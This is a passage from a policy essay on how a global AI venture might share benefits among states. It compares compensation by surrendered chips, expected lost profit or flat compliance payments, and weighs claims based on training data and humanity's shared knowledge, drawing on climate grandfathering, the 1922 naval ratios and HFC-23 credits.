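Measuring capability by AI chips would give Boria nine times Cassia's share, even though Cassia is poorer and has almost four times as many people. Neither need nor equality could justify that difference. A defender of this rule has to explain why a state should receive anything for giving up AI capability, and the explanation affects how much the state should receive.

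### Compensation, reward and inducement

Compensation makes up for a loss, so it should match the value a state gives up. *Just Emissions* (Caney 2012) gives an example from climate policy. A country that preserves a forest to absorb carbon loses the wood, the use of the land and the income from both. Similarly, a state that gives up building frontier models loses the profit they would have earned. It can still run existing models on its chips or rent the chips out, so it loses less than the value of its whole AI industry.

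A reward for restraint should match the state's sacrifice, which depends on both how much it gives up and how much it has left. A loss of $3 billion is 1 percent of Cassia's national income but 0.2 percent of Alta's. The state must also have chosen to make the sacrifice. If a stronger neighbour forces Cassia to close its laboratories, Cassia has not shown restraint, though it may be owed compensation.

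An inducement only has to be large enough to secure agreement. Suppose Boria expects racing to earn it $40 billion on average, and thinks a general ban would be worth $25 billion to it in safety. It would then sign for any dependable payment above $15 billion, even though its lost profit is $40 billion. A cautious government would therefore receive a smaller inducement than a reckless one with identical laboratories, because it places more value on the safety a ban brings.

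*Sharing the AI Windfall* is mainly about how the United States could use AI benefits to induce other states to make agreements. Allies could receive monitored access to the best American models in return for preventing the spread of AI weapons. Taiwan could receive protection and money for helping to secure supplies needed for AI development. Taiwan would give up no frontier models, so a formula based only on surrendered capability would leave it out. The essay also cites Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*, in which benefits would "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation" and so draw states into a safety coalition. One payment can both compensate a state and induce it to join, but negotiators still have to decide which purpose determines the amount.

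Money may not be enough to persuade China to stop. According to the essay, China might fear that the United States would break the agreement and keep the technology for itself. It might therefore demand some power as well, such as a say over how the most advanced models operate. The essay also warns that advanced AI could eventually let the leading country break its promises with few consequences. This fear applies especially to a dividend paid over decades, so an inducement may have to come early or be held by a third party that releases it on agreed terms.

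### How to measure what a state gives up

Installed computing power is the easiest measure to check, because inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can judge a country's researchers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that frontier training needs huge, visible data centres and that few companies supply the equipment. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59.

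But the number of chips a country has is only a rough guide to what it could build. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. OpenAI's older and weaker GPT-4 took five times as many. A country may also have plenty of chips but use them only to run other people's models.

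The founders could instead estimate each state's chance of reaching the frontier on its own. Scher's group, which proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, put the nearest Chinese company about six months behind the Americans and the next competitor probably a couple of years behind. Such gaps are hard to turn into probabilities, and a state's chance also depends on who else stops. If the United States and China both halted, the next competitor would have a much better chance than it has now.

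A third measure is the profit a state can expect to lose. Let *p* be its chance of success, *V* the profit that success would bring and *c* the cost of trying. The expected loss *L* of state *i* is

*Lᵢ = pᵢV − cᵢ*, or zero if that is negative

A state that would lose money by racing gives up nothing financially by agreeing not to race. The table compares three more invented countries, each of which would earn $1,000 billion if it succeeded. Doria has 5 percent of the world's computing power, but it rents most of its chips to foreign companies and has few AI researchers.

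| | Doria | Estia | Fenia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the world's computing power | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Chance of success | 1% | 15% | 4% |
| Cost of trying | $8 billion | $110 billion | $32 billion |
| Expected profit lost | $2 billion | $40 billion | $8 billion |
| Share by computing power | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Share by chance of success | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| Share by expected profit lost | 4% | 80% | 16% |

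Doria ranks first by computing power and last on the other two measures. Expected profit fits the idea of compensation best but is the easiest to distort. If Doria convinced the others that its chance was 1.5 percent instead of 1 percent, its expected loss would rise from $2 billion to $7 billion, and its share would more than triple, to 13 percent. Nobody can observe such a small difference in a chance like that. Chip counts are less relevant, but inspectors can verify them.

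The expected loss also depends on which alternative is used for comparison. Without the venture, Estia has a 15 percent chance of success. If the venture went ahead and Estia raced against it, the chance might fall to 5 percent, and racing would cost more than it was likely to earn. The founders could then say that Estia needs no inducement because it has no reason to race. Estia could reply that the venture has destroyed prospects worth $40 billion and should compensate it.

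### The debate over grandfathering

Allocating shares in proportion to the AI capability each state gives up is a form of grandfathering, which bases future entitlements on what each party already has or uses. Philosophers have discussed grandfathering mostly in connection with greenhouse gases. Under strict grandfathering, a country that produced 20 percent of past emissions would receive 20 percent of future emission permits for free.

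Caney wrote in 2009 that he knew of no moral or political philosopher who defended grandfathering, which gives countries emission rights in proportion to their past emissions. Knight (2012), in *What is grandfathering?*, summarises one of Caney's objections, which is that poor countries have emitted little and so could not develop enough to meet their people's basic needs. Knight separates this strict version from a moderate one, in which past emissions count in a country's favour alongside other considerations. Actual policies have been closer to the moderate version. The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, required most rich countries to cut emissions to 92 percent of their 1990 level, but allowed Iceland 110 percent and set no limits for poor countries.

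The philosopher Luc Bovens argued in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (2011) that past use has some moral weight. John Locke held that people can acquire common land by working it if they leave "enough and as good" for others and waste nothing. Bovens extends this to a lake where people begin boating in 1800. There is room for everyone until about 1960, when more boats would spoil the lake. The authorities then license the existing boats, and newcomers have to buy a licence from an owner. Bovens sees very little wrong with this and asks why the atmosphere should be so different, since the first steam engines also did no noticeable harm and their owners invested in good faith.

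Bovens thinks it would border on "moral madness" to keep historical shares forever if Americans had emitted a hundred times as much per person as Indians when the limit was reached. Someone without a boat licence can find another hobby or another lake, but a country without emission rights could remain in dire poverty.

Bovens also draws on a case from Nozick, in which every well in a desert dries up except one. Nozick thought the owner could not charge whatever he liked if he had merely been lucky, but perhaps could if his good management had saved the well. Bovens adds that this justification soon weakens as the well passes to the owner's heirs. His scheme would start from unequal emission rights and move steadily towards equality. It would also take account of poverty, waste, and the pollution that rich countries caused after emissions had passed the safe limit.

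Knight objects that the right to claim unowned resources seems fair only because everyone has it, but people born after everything has been claimed do not have it. He also finds it absurd that polluting should in itself earn anyone a right to pollute more. But he defends moderate grandfathering because people in high-emitting countries depend on cars and large amounts of electricity, so the same cut in emissions may hurt them more. Rudolf Schuessler's *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering* (2017) also rejects Bovens's argument and proposes one based on luck.

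In one respect, Locke's reasoning fits AI better than pollution, because companies pay for their chips, whereas nobody paid for the atmosphere. The limited resource in AI is the number of frontier projects the world can safely tolerate, like the room on Bovens's lake. States that invested while there was still room would have a stronger claim than states that joined after the danger became serious. But if AI becomes as important as Forethought expects, the countries left out will be much more like those without industry than those without boats.

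Knight's practical argument also applies here, because stopping frontier development hurts a country more if many of its workers and businesses depend on it. That is a reason to help the country with the transition, but such help need not last as long as equity does.

Caney's broader objection in *Just Emissions* is to dividing one good in isolation. Although he is an egalitarian, he rejects equal emission rights per person because he thinks justice concerns people's lives as a whole, including poverty, trade and health. The same objection can be made to allocating shares by the AI capability a state gives up, since this compensates a rich country for the AI profits it will lose but not a poor country that never had a chance to earn any.

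### The Washington naval ratios

The Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 based naval limits on existing capability. The United States, Britain and Japan were in a naval race that strained their budgets. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years, scrap many of those they had, and limit their tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3. France and Italy each received 1.75 on the same scale, according to the US Navy.

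Hughes defended the ratio in a US State Department telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*. He wrote that the United States had based it on the fleets as they stood, including the work already done on unfinished ships, rather than choosing a figure for Japan. He said that by this count Japan had closer to half of American strength, and that he had offered 60 percent to be generous. Japan wanted slightly more because of its geographical position. Hughes replied that allowing claims based on national needs would restart the naval arms race.

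Japan's delegates had their own count of existing naval strength, which put Britain, the United States and Japan at 147 : 100 : 70.5, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021). The table converts both ratios into shares of the three fleets combined.

| | Britain | United States | Japan | Japan as a percentage of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes's proposal | 38.5% | 38.5% | 23.1% | 60% |
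| Japan's count | 46.3% | 31.5% | 22.2% | 70.5% |

Japan's own figures would have given it a slightly smaller share of the total. But its navy expected to fight the Americans and thought it needed at least 70 percent of their strength to win, so the last column mattered more. States that fear each other may treat shares in an AI venture the same way, especially if the shares carry votes. A government might then accept a smaller share to keep a rival's share down.

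Even battleships were hard to count. The Australian Press Association's *The Position of Japan* reported that a half-built ship counted as half a ship. Japanese newspapers disputed the American plan to scrap the *Mutsu*, saying it was already in service. The Aust. and N.Z. Cable Association's *Capital Ships* listed 582,050 tons for Britain and 525,850 for the United States, and said the fleets were considered equal because the British ships were older. Anyone counting AI chips would need similar adjustments for half-finished data centres and older chips.

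Japan eventually accepted 60 percent, partly to protect its finances and its relations with the United States. In return, it obtained a ban on further fortification of Pacific islands. The treaty did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers and other smaller ships, so the powers had to address that at another conference in 1930. By then, opponents in the Japanese navy had begun to challenge the agreement.

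The conference shows that rivals can agree to stop roughly where they are, and that measuring by existing strength can help them do it. It is a weaker precedent for paying states for what they give up, because the stronger navies won the right to keep more ships but nobody paid them for the ships they scrapped.

### Factories that earned credits for destroying HFC-23

The naval powers presumably had not built their fleets to earn larger quotas. But people who know in advance that they will be compensated for giving something up may produce more of it.

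Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23. It traps more than 10,000 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide, according to *The Perverse Logic of Offsets* (2019). Under the Clean Development Mechanism, which the Kyoto Protocol created, factories in developing countries could earn credits for destroying the gas and sell them to rich countries with emission targets.

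*Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) explains that the credits from such projects could be worth far more than the cost of destroying the waste gas. Mongabay's *Carbon credit market for HFC-23 racked by fraud* (2011) quotes a campaigner who said that Indian producers had reported twice as much revenue from the credits as from the refrigerant they made.

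Factories seem to have responded to the credits. *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, an analysis of data from registered projects, found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. The campaign group EIA (2010) described two plants that generated more waste per unit of refrigerant once credits became available. The effect on total emissions is less certain, because the rules also denied credit for some genuine reductions.

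The scheme had safeguards meant to establish how much gas the factories would have produced anyway, but Calel (2011) judged from the evidence that they had failed. The scheme also limited how much production could earn credits, but EIA reported that several plants produced just the eligible amount each year. The limit may have prevented even greater production, but it also gave factories a production target.

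Recipients could also threaten to release the gas if the payments stopped. When the European Union and others moved to exclude the credits from their carbon markets, an official at a Chinese government fund warned that factories would stop destroying the gas, Climate Control News reported in *China threatens to vent*. Manufacturers in the United States and Europe, meanwhile, were destroying theirs voluntarily.

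A capability key could have the same effect on chips, by paying states to build up the capability that the venture wants them to give up. Suppose the venture reserves $10 billion a year for renouncing states and divides it between Boria, with 90,000 chips, and Cassia, with 10,000, so that each chip brings in $100,000 a year. If chips cost $40,000, Cassia could buy another 90,000 for $3.6 billion and raise its income from $1 billion to $5.3 billion a year, earning back the money in about ten months. Boria's income would fall from $9 billion to $4.7 billion, so Boria would want more chips too.

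### What a cut-off date does

The founders could remove this incentive by counting only the chips each state had on a past date. This works if nobody expected payment at the time and everyone believes the date will never change. But proposals for sharing AI's benefits have been public for several years, so some governments may already have bought chips partly with a payment in mind.

Any single date is also somewhat arbitrary. Knight gives the example of a cold country with an unusually warm winter in the year used to measure emissions, which then receives too few permits for the colder years that follow. A state whose main data centre opened a week after the cut-off could similarly complain that its share was too small. The founders could average each state's capability over several years and give partial credit for unfinished data centres, as the naval powers did for unfinished ships.

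Latecomers are a bigger problem. Suppose Cassia builds a serious frontier programme two years after the cut-off. Its agreement to stop is now worth as much to the others as Boria's, but its share under the key is still based on 10,000 chips. If the founders offer it more, every other state will see that it can gain a larger share by building late. If they refuse, Cassia may decide to race.

A cut-off date also disadvantages states that held back early. Imagine that Boria has a neighbour of the same size and wealth, which decided in 2023 that frontier AI was too dangerous and built no data centres for it. On the cut-off date Boria has 90,000 chips and its neighbour has none, so the neighbour receives nothing. If the shares are meant to reward restraint, this is backwards, because the neighbour held back first and without compensation. The other two reasons for the shares give the neighbour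 a weaker claim, because the treaty takes nothing further away from it and nobody needs to persuade it to do what it is already doing.

If a state held back from AI out of caution, the founders could credit it with the chips it might have bought, judging by its income and number of engineers. But many rich countries without much AI would then claim to have held back for that reason, and few could prove it.

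### Whether a state may charge for not endangering others

If frontier development outside the venture is dangerous, a state that stops is arguably only doing its duty, and nobody deserves compensation for doing their duty. Bovens compares concessions made to large greenhouse gas emitters for purely pragmatic reasons with concessions to the Mafia, which may prevent bloodshed without being fair. Knight similarly observes that paying protection money under threat may be permissible, but that this does not justify the extortion.

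Nozick considered payments of this sort in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Unlike someone who buys bread from a baker, a person who pays a stranger not to harm him is no better off than if the stranger had never existed. Nozick called this an unproductive exchange and denied that people had a right to make a living from it.

Nozick accepted some payments for refraining from an action. Suppose a neighbour plans to put up an ugly building on his own land, as he has a right to do. Nozick thought that paying him to drop the plan is a productive exchange if he really wanted the building, but an unproductive one if he drew up the plan only to sell its cancellation. Nozick treated blackmail similarly. Someone who knows a secret may charge for silence, but only as much as he gives up by staying silent, such as the fee a publisher would have paid him for the story.

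By this test, Estia could charge up to the $40 billion it expected to earn, and a state that built a laboratory only to sell its closure could charge nothing. Nozick's view allows compensation for a loss but not payment beyond it. Applying the test requires knowing a government's motives, which are often mixed. The HFC-23 factories had real customers for their refrigerant, even if some increased production to earn more credits.

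Nozick's treatment of risk may justify smaller payments. He thought people who forbid an epileptic to drive should compensate him for the disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis, but owe nothing to someone they forbid to play Russian roulette on strangers. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10 percent risk of human extinction as unacceptable. By that standard, unrestricted AI development looks much more like roulette than driving.

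A renouncing state can reply that frontier training is lawful and valuable. Scher and colleagues themselves list the loss of beneficial capabilities among the downsides of a halt. The founders of a venture are in an especially weak position to deny this value, since they intend to sell the same technology. If they argue that one careful project is safe but twenty competing ones are not, then each project is dangerous mainly because of the others, and the one that continues benefits when the others withdraw. It seems fair for the continuing project to pay the states that withdrew something in return.

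### A flat payment for compliance

The founders could avoid valuing each state's threat by paying every state that complies the same amount, which is similar to MacAskill's proposal to reserve equity for states in good standing. Cassia would then gain nothing from buying chips. A state that had held back early would receive as much as Boria, and nobody would have to estimate any state's chance of success. If the founders paid the same amount per person instead of per state, they would also avoid paying far more for each Tuvaluan than for each Indian.

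The reward for compliance could also be access to technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that only countries with certified regulation should be able to import advanced chips. This condition is based on how a state behaves rather than how dangerous it could become. However, inspectors would have to check that states that had given up AI capability used the chips only for permitted work.

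A flat payment doesn't account for the very different amounts states would lose by stopping. If Doria, Estia and Fenia cared only about money, they would need at least $2 billion, $40 billion and $8 billion to make up for their lost profits, or $50 billion altogether. A flat payment of $10 billion each would satisfy Doria and Fenia but leave Estia in the race. Raising it to $40 billion each would satisfy all three but cost $120 billion. Trade penalties could make racing less attractive to Estia, though the agreement would then depend partly on a threat.

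Another option is to add a one-off payment for costs that a state can document, such as a half-built data centre with no other use. NRDC's *Making Climate Change and Ozone Treaties Work Together to Curb HFC-23* recommended ending the overpayment for destroying HFC-23, and payments here should likewise not exceed costs. A state that spends $1 billion on a data centre and gets $1 billion back has no financial reason to build another. But Estia may still refuse, because most of what it would give up is the chance of winning a prize, which this payment would not cover.

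## Claims based on training data and shared human knowledge

A country with no chips to give up may still have helped to build AI, because models learn from text, images and code that people around the world produced. This fact is the basis for two claims. The data claim is that identifiable people supplied training data and deserve a return on it. The inheritance claim is that AI depends on knowledge that past generations left to everyone, so everyone should benefit, including people who have never written anything online. Paying people for their data would favour countries whose languages are most common online, while the inheritance claim supports equal shares per person.

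### Anthropic's memo on paying data producers

In the summer of 2021, when Anthropic was a few months old, a memo called "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers" circulated among its leaders. The memo became public as an exhibit in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors. RadicalxChange, a group that promotes new forms of shared ownership, describes it in *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026). The group does not know who wrote the memo, although its earlier announcement, *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity* (2026), credited the framework to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

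The memo criticized AI companies for training models on the work of many scattered people, keeping the profits and eventually making that work obsolete. It proposed treating a trained model as a kind of company in which the people who supplied the data would hold equity in proportion to their contributions. AI companies would grant this equity voluntarily at first, but it would later become normal practice and finally a legal right.

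Under this plan, people would own part of a particular model, which is awkward for a venture that keeps building new ones. A writer whose work helped train one model may contribute nothing to the next. If the venture replaced its model every two years, it would have to recalculate the data shares just as often.

No AI company has adopted the plan. RadicalxChange explains that a company that paid for data would be at a disadvantage against competitors that used it for free. A global venture could avoid this problem, because its members would have agreed not to train frontier models elsewhere. But it would be the only buyer of data for such models, and individual writers already have very little bargaining power against a handful of AI companies. RadicalxChange wants American antitrust law to let writers bargain together, as farm cooperatives have been able to do since 1922. In a venture, governments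 could bargain for their own writers, though some governments might keep the proceeds.

Creators currently receive little for their data. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) examined 73 public data deals and found that most of the value went to companies that aggregate data, while documented royalties for creators rounded to zero. In the *Bartz* case, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work before costs, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*. The total is less than 1 percent of the $170 billion valuation the company was seeking in August 2025. The settlement resolves a complaint about downloading pirated books and gives the authors no stake in the models.

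### Valuing data by mixtures and scaling laws

AI companies often object that calculating what each piece of data is worth would take too much computation. Calculating Shapley values, for example, would require comparing a model's performance across an astronomical number of combinations of web pages. RadicalxChange says the economist Glen Weyl and the computer scientist Raul Castro Fernandez have proposed estimating the value of broad kinds of data instead.

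Weyl and Castro Fernandez's method uses the data mixture and scaling laws, both of which developers learn during training. The data mixture is the proportion of the training data that comes from each source. Scaling laws describe how a model's performance improves as its developers add data and computing power. Weyl and Castro Fernandez would use the scaling laws to decide how much money should go to data as a whole, and the mixture to divide that money among the sources.

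One way to turn this into payments has four steps:

1. The developers train several small models on different amounts and mixtures of data, and measure each one's loss, which is a score for its prediction errors. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* shows that a few small training runs can predict the loss of a much larger model.
2. They estimate how much worse the full-sized model would be with slightly less data, and convert the difference into money. Suppose that 1 percent less data would reduce the venture's revenue by 0.2 percent.
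3. They pay for all the data at the rate that the last 1 percent earns. A hundred times 0.2 percent is 20 percent, so if revenue is $200 billion, data receives $40 billion.
4. They divide the $40 billion according to the mixture. If 60 percent of the data came from Alta, 30 percent from Boria and 10 percent from Cassia, the three countries receive $24 billion, $12 billion and $4 billion.

That comes to $1,200 per person in Alta, $150 in Boria and $13 in Cassia. Sharing the same $40 billion equally would give everyone $100.

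The second step is probably the hardest. A slightly lower loss might let a model do a valuable job for the first time, or it might make no difference that customers would pay for. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) lists estimating data's contribution to production among the field's open problems.

The mixture is also a crude guide to quality, because a page of advertising counts as much as an equally long page of a medical textbook. *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026) criticises scaling laws for valuing data only by its size. Developers partly correct for this by training on good sources several times. But each repetition adds less than the one before, so five passes over a source contribute less than the same amount of fresh text of equal quality.

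Paying creators according to how much their data improves an AI system would mainly change how revenue is divided among them. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models two creators. If one creator's data adds three times as much quality as the other's, that creator receives 75 percent of the creators' revenue under quality weighting, compared with 50 percent under an equal split, but the total stays the same. In one case the paper analyses, the weaker creator still loses all direct sales to the AI, so a more accurate division of the money need not protect the people whose work AI replaces.

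### Payment by data and the languages of the web

Many developers train on text from Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes free copies of billions of web pages. Common Crawl acknowledges that English is overrepresented and has asked speakers of other languages to suggest more sites. English accounted for 49.5 percent of websites in August 2026, Spanish for 6.0 percent and German for 5.9 percent, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*.

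Some widely spoken languages barely appear in a 2026 crawl. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated analysis of the crawl, puts Gujarati at 0.0127 percent of pages and Amharic at 0.0046 percent. The 1.7 billion is a preliminary estimate of the number of people whose native language accounts for less than 0.1 percent of pages.

Suppose the venture divided $100 billion according to each language's share of the web. The table compares the payment per native speaker with what each person would receive if the venture divided the money equally among everyone in the world.

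| Language | Native speakers | Share of the web | Payment by web share | Equal payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | about 90 million | 5.9% of websites | $66 | $12.50 |
| Gujarati | 65.5 million | 0.0127% of pages | $0.19 | $12.50 |
| Amharic | 35 million | 0.0046% of pages | $0.13 | $12.50 |

The comparison is rough because the German figure counts websites and the others count pages, but this can hardly explain a difference of more than 300 to 1 between German and Gujarati. A better explanation is that Germans have had more money, schooling and Internet access with which to create web content, and paying states in proportion to their data would reward these advantages again.

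The figures understate what Gujarati speakers have contributed, because many of them write in English. The founders would struggle to correct for this, because English text could come from the United States, India, Nigeria or almost anywhere else, and web addresses often don't show where a text was written. Common Crawl found that 55 percent of addresses in a 2025 crawl were on generic domains, and it notes that domains such as .com and .net cannot be mapped to a region.

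Smaller languages would do better if the venture paid for how much each page improved the model. After a model has been trained on billions of English pages, another one improves it very little, but a few thousand good Amharic pages might greatly improve its Amharic. But this improvement would bring in little revenue if most Amharic speakers could not afford the product.

A page count would also reward governments for publishing junk, which language models can now write in bulk. A cut-off date would prevent this more easily than it prevents countries from buying chips, because most of the relevant text already exists. But a cut-off would give nobody a reason to produce the new data that later models need.

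The claim based on training data also belongs to the writers, artists and programmers who produced the data, not to everyone who speaks their language. A German who has never published anything has no better claim than a Gujarati speaker who hasn't. This makes it hard to justify giving whole countries larger shares, and suggests that the venture should directly pay the people who supplied the data, as it pays its engineers.

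### The tree of knowledge

An Amharic-speaking farmer who has never been online has almost no claim based on training data, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that she should still benefit from AI. Developers depend on an immense stock of ideas and methods, which Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call the global tree of knowledge. It includes Leibniz's work on binary logic and current research at universities and companies, and no single company or country could have created it.

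One version of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument concerns the past. Science is a practice that has lasted for many generations, and one of its norms is that people who draw on shared knowledge should add to it. Volvo did something like this in 1959, when it let other manufacturers use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties. The developers of a dangerous AI model may have good reason not to publish it, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think they can give back in other ways, for instance by providing useful services or by spending some of the proceeds on the health and education of future contributors.

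Nozick denied that people can create an obligation by giving someone benefits he did not request. He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns entertaining everyone for a day. In Nozick's view, a resident who has enjoyed the broadcasts from his window does not have to give up a day when his turn comes. Similarly, an AI developer never asked Newton to discover the laws of motion.

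Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that developers make a huge industrial effort to gather existing knowledge, train models on it and sell the results, which is much more than passively enjoying it. In Nozick's story, developers would be like a resident who recorded the broadcasts and sold copies. Many people would agree that this resident owes the neighbours something, even if the listener at the window does not.

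The reply argues convincingly that the developers owe a debt but does not establish that they owe it to everyone. A neighbour who never broadcast anything has no obvious claim to the money from the recordings. Nozick was also asking whether others may force people to pay, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that a duty of fairness might exist without being enforceable. Nozick's objection hardly matters if private companies join the venture voluntarily, but it still applies if a treaty compels them to hand over equity.

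The other version of the argument concerns people alive today. AI companies need minerals, electricity, educated workers and stable economies, which miners, teachers and taxpayers help to provide. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that wages and taxes fully repay these people. They consider the objection that some people, such as young children or the inhabitants of remote islands, contribute nothing. They answer that nobody can trace every contribution, so the best practical solution is to share the benefits with everyone.

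This supports equal shares only where contributions cannot be traced. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote the philosopher John Broome, who held that stronger claims require more satisfaction than weaker ones. If investigators could show that a mining region had supplied much and received little, its people should get more than the average share.

Inherited knowledge provides a better argument for equality. Nobody now living in Britain helped Newton, and nobody now living in Germany helped Leibniz, so their work doesn't entitle either country to a larger share. Britons, Germans and Ethiopians have all inherited this work without earning it, and none has a better claim to it than the others.

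### Knowledge as common property

*Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV that the Vatican published in May 2026, makes a religious argument for sharing AI. In paragraph 65, Leo restates the Catholic principle that God gave the earth's goods to the whole human family, and that everyone has a right to use them, now and in the future. Paragraph 66 accepts private property but subordinates it to this principle. In paragraph 67, Leo extends the principle to patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data.

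The extension is harder to defend than the original principle, because people make algorithms but not soil or water. Leo's main reason is that when a few people hold these goods without adequate sharing, the gap widens between those who can take part in the digital revolution and those who cannot. Someone who does not believe that God gave humanity the earth can accept this reason too. But it favours wider access and help for people who are excluded, and does not require equal ownership.

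If the inheritance also belongs to future generations, a present government should not be free to sell its share. RadicalxChange notes that when Russia gave its citizens shares in state enterprises in the 1990s, well-placed buyers quickly bought them cheaply. Making shares in the venture non-transferable would prevent something similar, but a poor country could then not sell its share to pay for earthquake relief.

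The law of the sea treats deep-seabed minerals as the common heritage of humankind, a secular version of common ownership. No state may claim these minerals, but a company with a mining contract owns what it brings up and pays the International Seabed Authority in return. Applied to AI, this approach would support charging developers a royalty for using shared knowledge while letting them keep the models they build from it.

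Gabriel and Kasirzadeh write that René Cassin, who helped write the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, also regarded science as part of humanity's common heritage. But no equivalent of the seabed treaty covers scientific knowledge, so the founders of a venture would have to create the royalty themselves.

### An American dividend from humanity's knowledge

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders argues for public ownership on the grounds that AI companies built their models on the collective knowledge of humanity, and that "the wealth it generates must benefit humanity". However, his American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would pay the fund's dividends to Americans.

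Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a one-time tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. The tax would give the government half of each company. Broadband Breakfast explains that if a company also has other businesses, the public would own part of only the AI business. An independent commission would manage the fund, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Roll Call judged in June 2026 that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

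Sanders expects the fund to be worth about $7 trillion and to pay each American $1,000 at first. For 340 million people, that would cost $340 billion, enough to give everyone in the world $42.50. Participants in the discussion behind RadicalxChange's essay raised the concern that people around the world contribute but only Americans would receive the dividend.

The limits of American law explain why the bill taxes companies in the United States, but not why only Americans would receive the money. Congress can spend tax revenue abroad, as it does with foreign aid.

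Sanders cites Norway's oil fund as a precedent, and the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* cites Alaska's, which paid every Alaskan $1,000 in 2025. International law allows a state to treat the oil under its territory as its own, but human knowledge doesn't lie in any particular territory. Sanders calls this knowledge a public resource, but the public he credits with producing it is mankind.

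He could argue that a government has special duties to its own citizens. Nagel's view that duties of equality stop at borders would support this, but it would support paying Americans whether or not AI used the world's knowledge. If the knowledge belongs to humanity, the United States would be collecting payment on everyone's behalf and giving it only to its own citizens.

A more promising defence is that Americans contributed more than other people. Their taxes paid for much of the research behind AI, and AI companies rely on American universities, courts and power grids. This could justify giving Americans a larger share, but probably not the entire dividend. Americans already benefit from the wages and taxes the companies pay, and they would probably own much of the half that remained privately owned.

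American workers may also need compensation if AI takes their jobs. But call-centre workers in the Philippines could lose theirs too, with less support from their government. The bill could even leave foreigners worse off than they are now. A Dutch pension fund with $100 million of stock in an AI company would lose half its stake, and nobody in the Netherlands would receive a dividend.

The limit is easier to accept as a first step, because a national fund is simpler to create than a global one and Congress could add foreign recipients later. If half the $340 billion were split equally among Americans and half equally among everyone in the world, including Americans, each American would receive about $520 and everyone else about $21. That would still favour Americans heavily, but it would recognise that others have a claim.

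### How much of the profit these claims can justify

Knowledge and data do not produce AI on their own. *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026) lists data, computing power, expertise and energy as the most important inputs. A model needs all four, so the suppliers of each input could say that the venture would earn nothing without them, but they cannot all receive 100 percent of the revenue.

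In the earlier example, data received 20 percent because the venture paid for all of it at the rate that the last 1 percent earned. If revenue rose with the fifth root of the amount of data, which fits that example, halving the data would reduce revenue by only 13 percent. If the founders instead used the Shapley value and treated all four inputs as indispensable, data would receive a quarter. The suppliers could ask for far more based on the cost of replacing the data, which would mean paying people to write all the text again. But most of the original writers had other reasons to write it.

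The venture normally pays for chips, electricity and labour before it calculates its profit. If it treated data as another cost, states would divide only the profit left after paying for it. Alta's people would already have been paid for their writing, so Alta would not need a larger share of the equity just because they had written a lot.

The inheritance claim is harder to measure because shared knowledge contributes to every input. Chip designers use physics that others discovered, and engineers learned from other people's textbooks. Counting all these contributions could attribute the venture's entire revenue to inherited knowledge. Few people accept this reasoning for other businesses, however. They don't think that humanity owns a bakery's profits, even though baking depends on centuries of agriculture and chemistry.

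The owners of AI companies can add that learning from a book leaves it available to everyone else. An ordinary company therefore takes nothing away from humanity when it uses shared knowledge. A venture with a legal monopoly does take something away, because other people keep the knowledge but lose permission to use it for frontier AI. This comes close to breaking Locke's condition of leaving "enough and as good" for others.

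It also suggests a rough limit to the claim. Suppose the venture's profit would be $50 billion in open competition and $200 billion under the treaty's protection. The inheritance claim is strongest for the extra $150 billion, or $375 for each person in Alta, Boria and Cassia. The founders would still have to compensate investors for their risk before dividing the rest.

The computer scientist Nick Vincent has proposed a tax that would keep a developer from paying for the same data twice. By default, the developer would owe the public for data it could not account for. In his example, the taxable amount starts at $5 billion and falls to $2.5 billion if the developer can show that half the data behind the model's abilities came from licensed or otherwise fair sources. A venture could similarly pay the suppliers it can identify, treat the remaining data as part of the common inheritance, and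 divide the proceeds from that share equally among everyone.

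## What each key would give each country

Governments will want to know their own percentages, so the figures below are for real countries instead of invented ones. The figures assume that all 193 UN members join the venture and that the founders divide all of it by a single key.

### National shares under six keys

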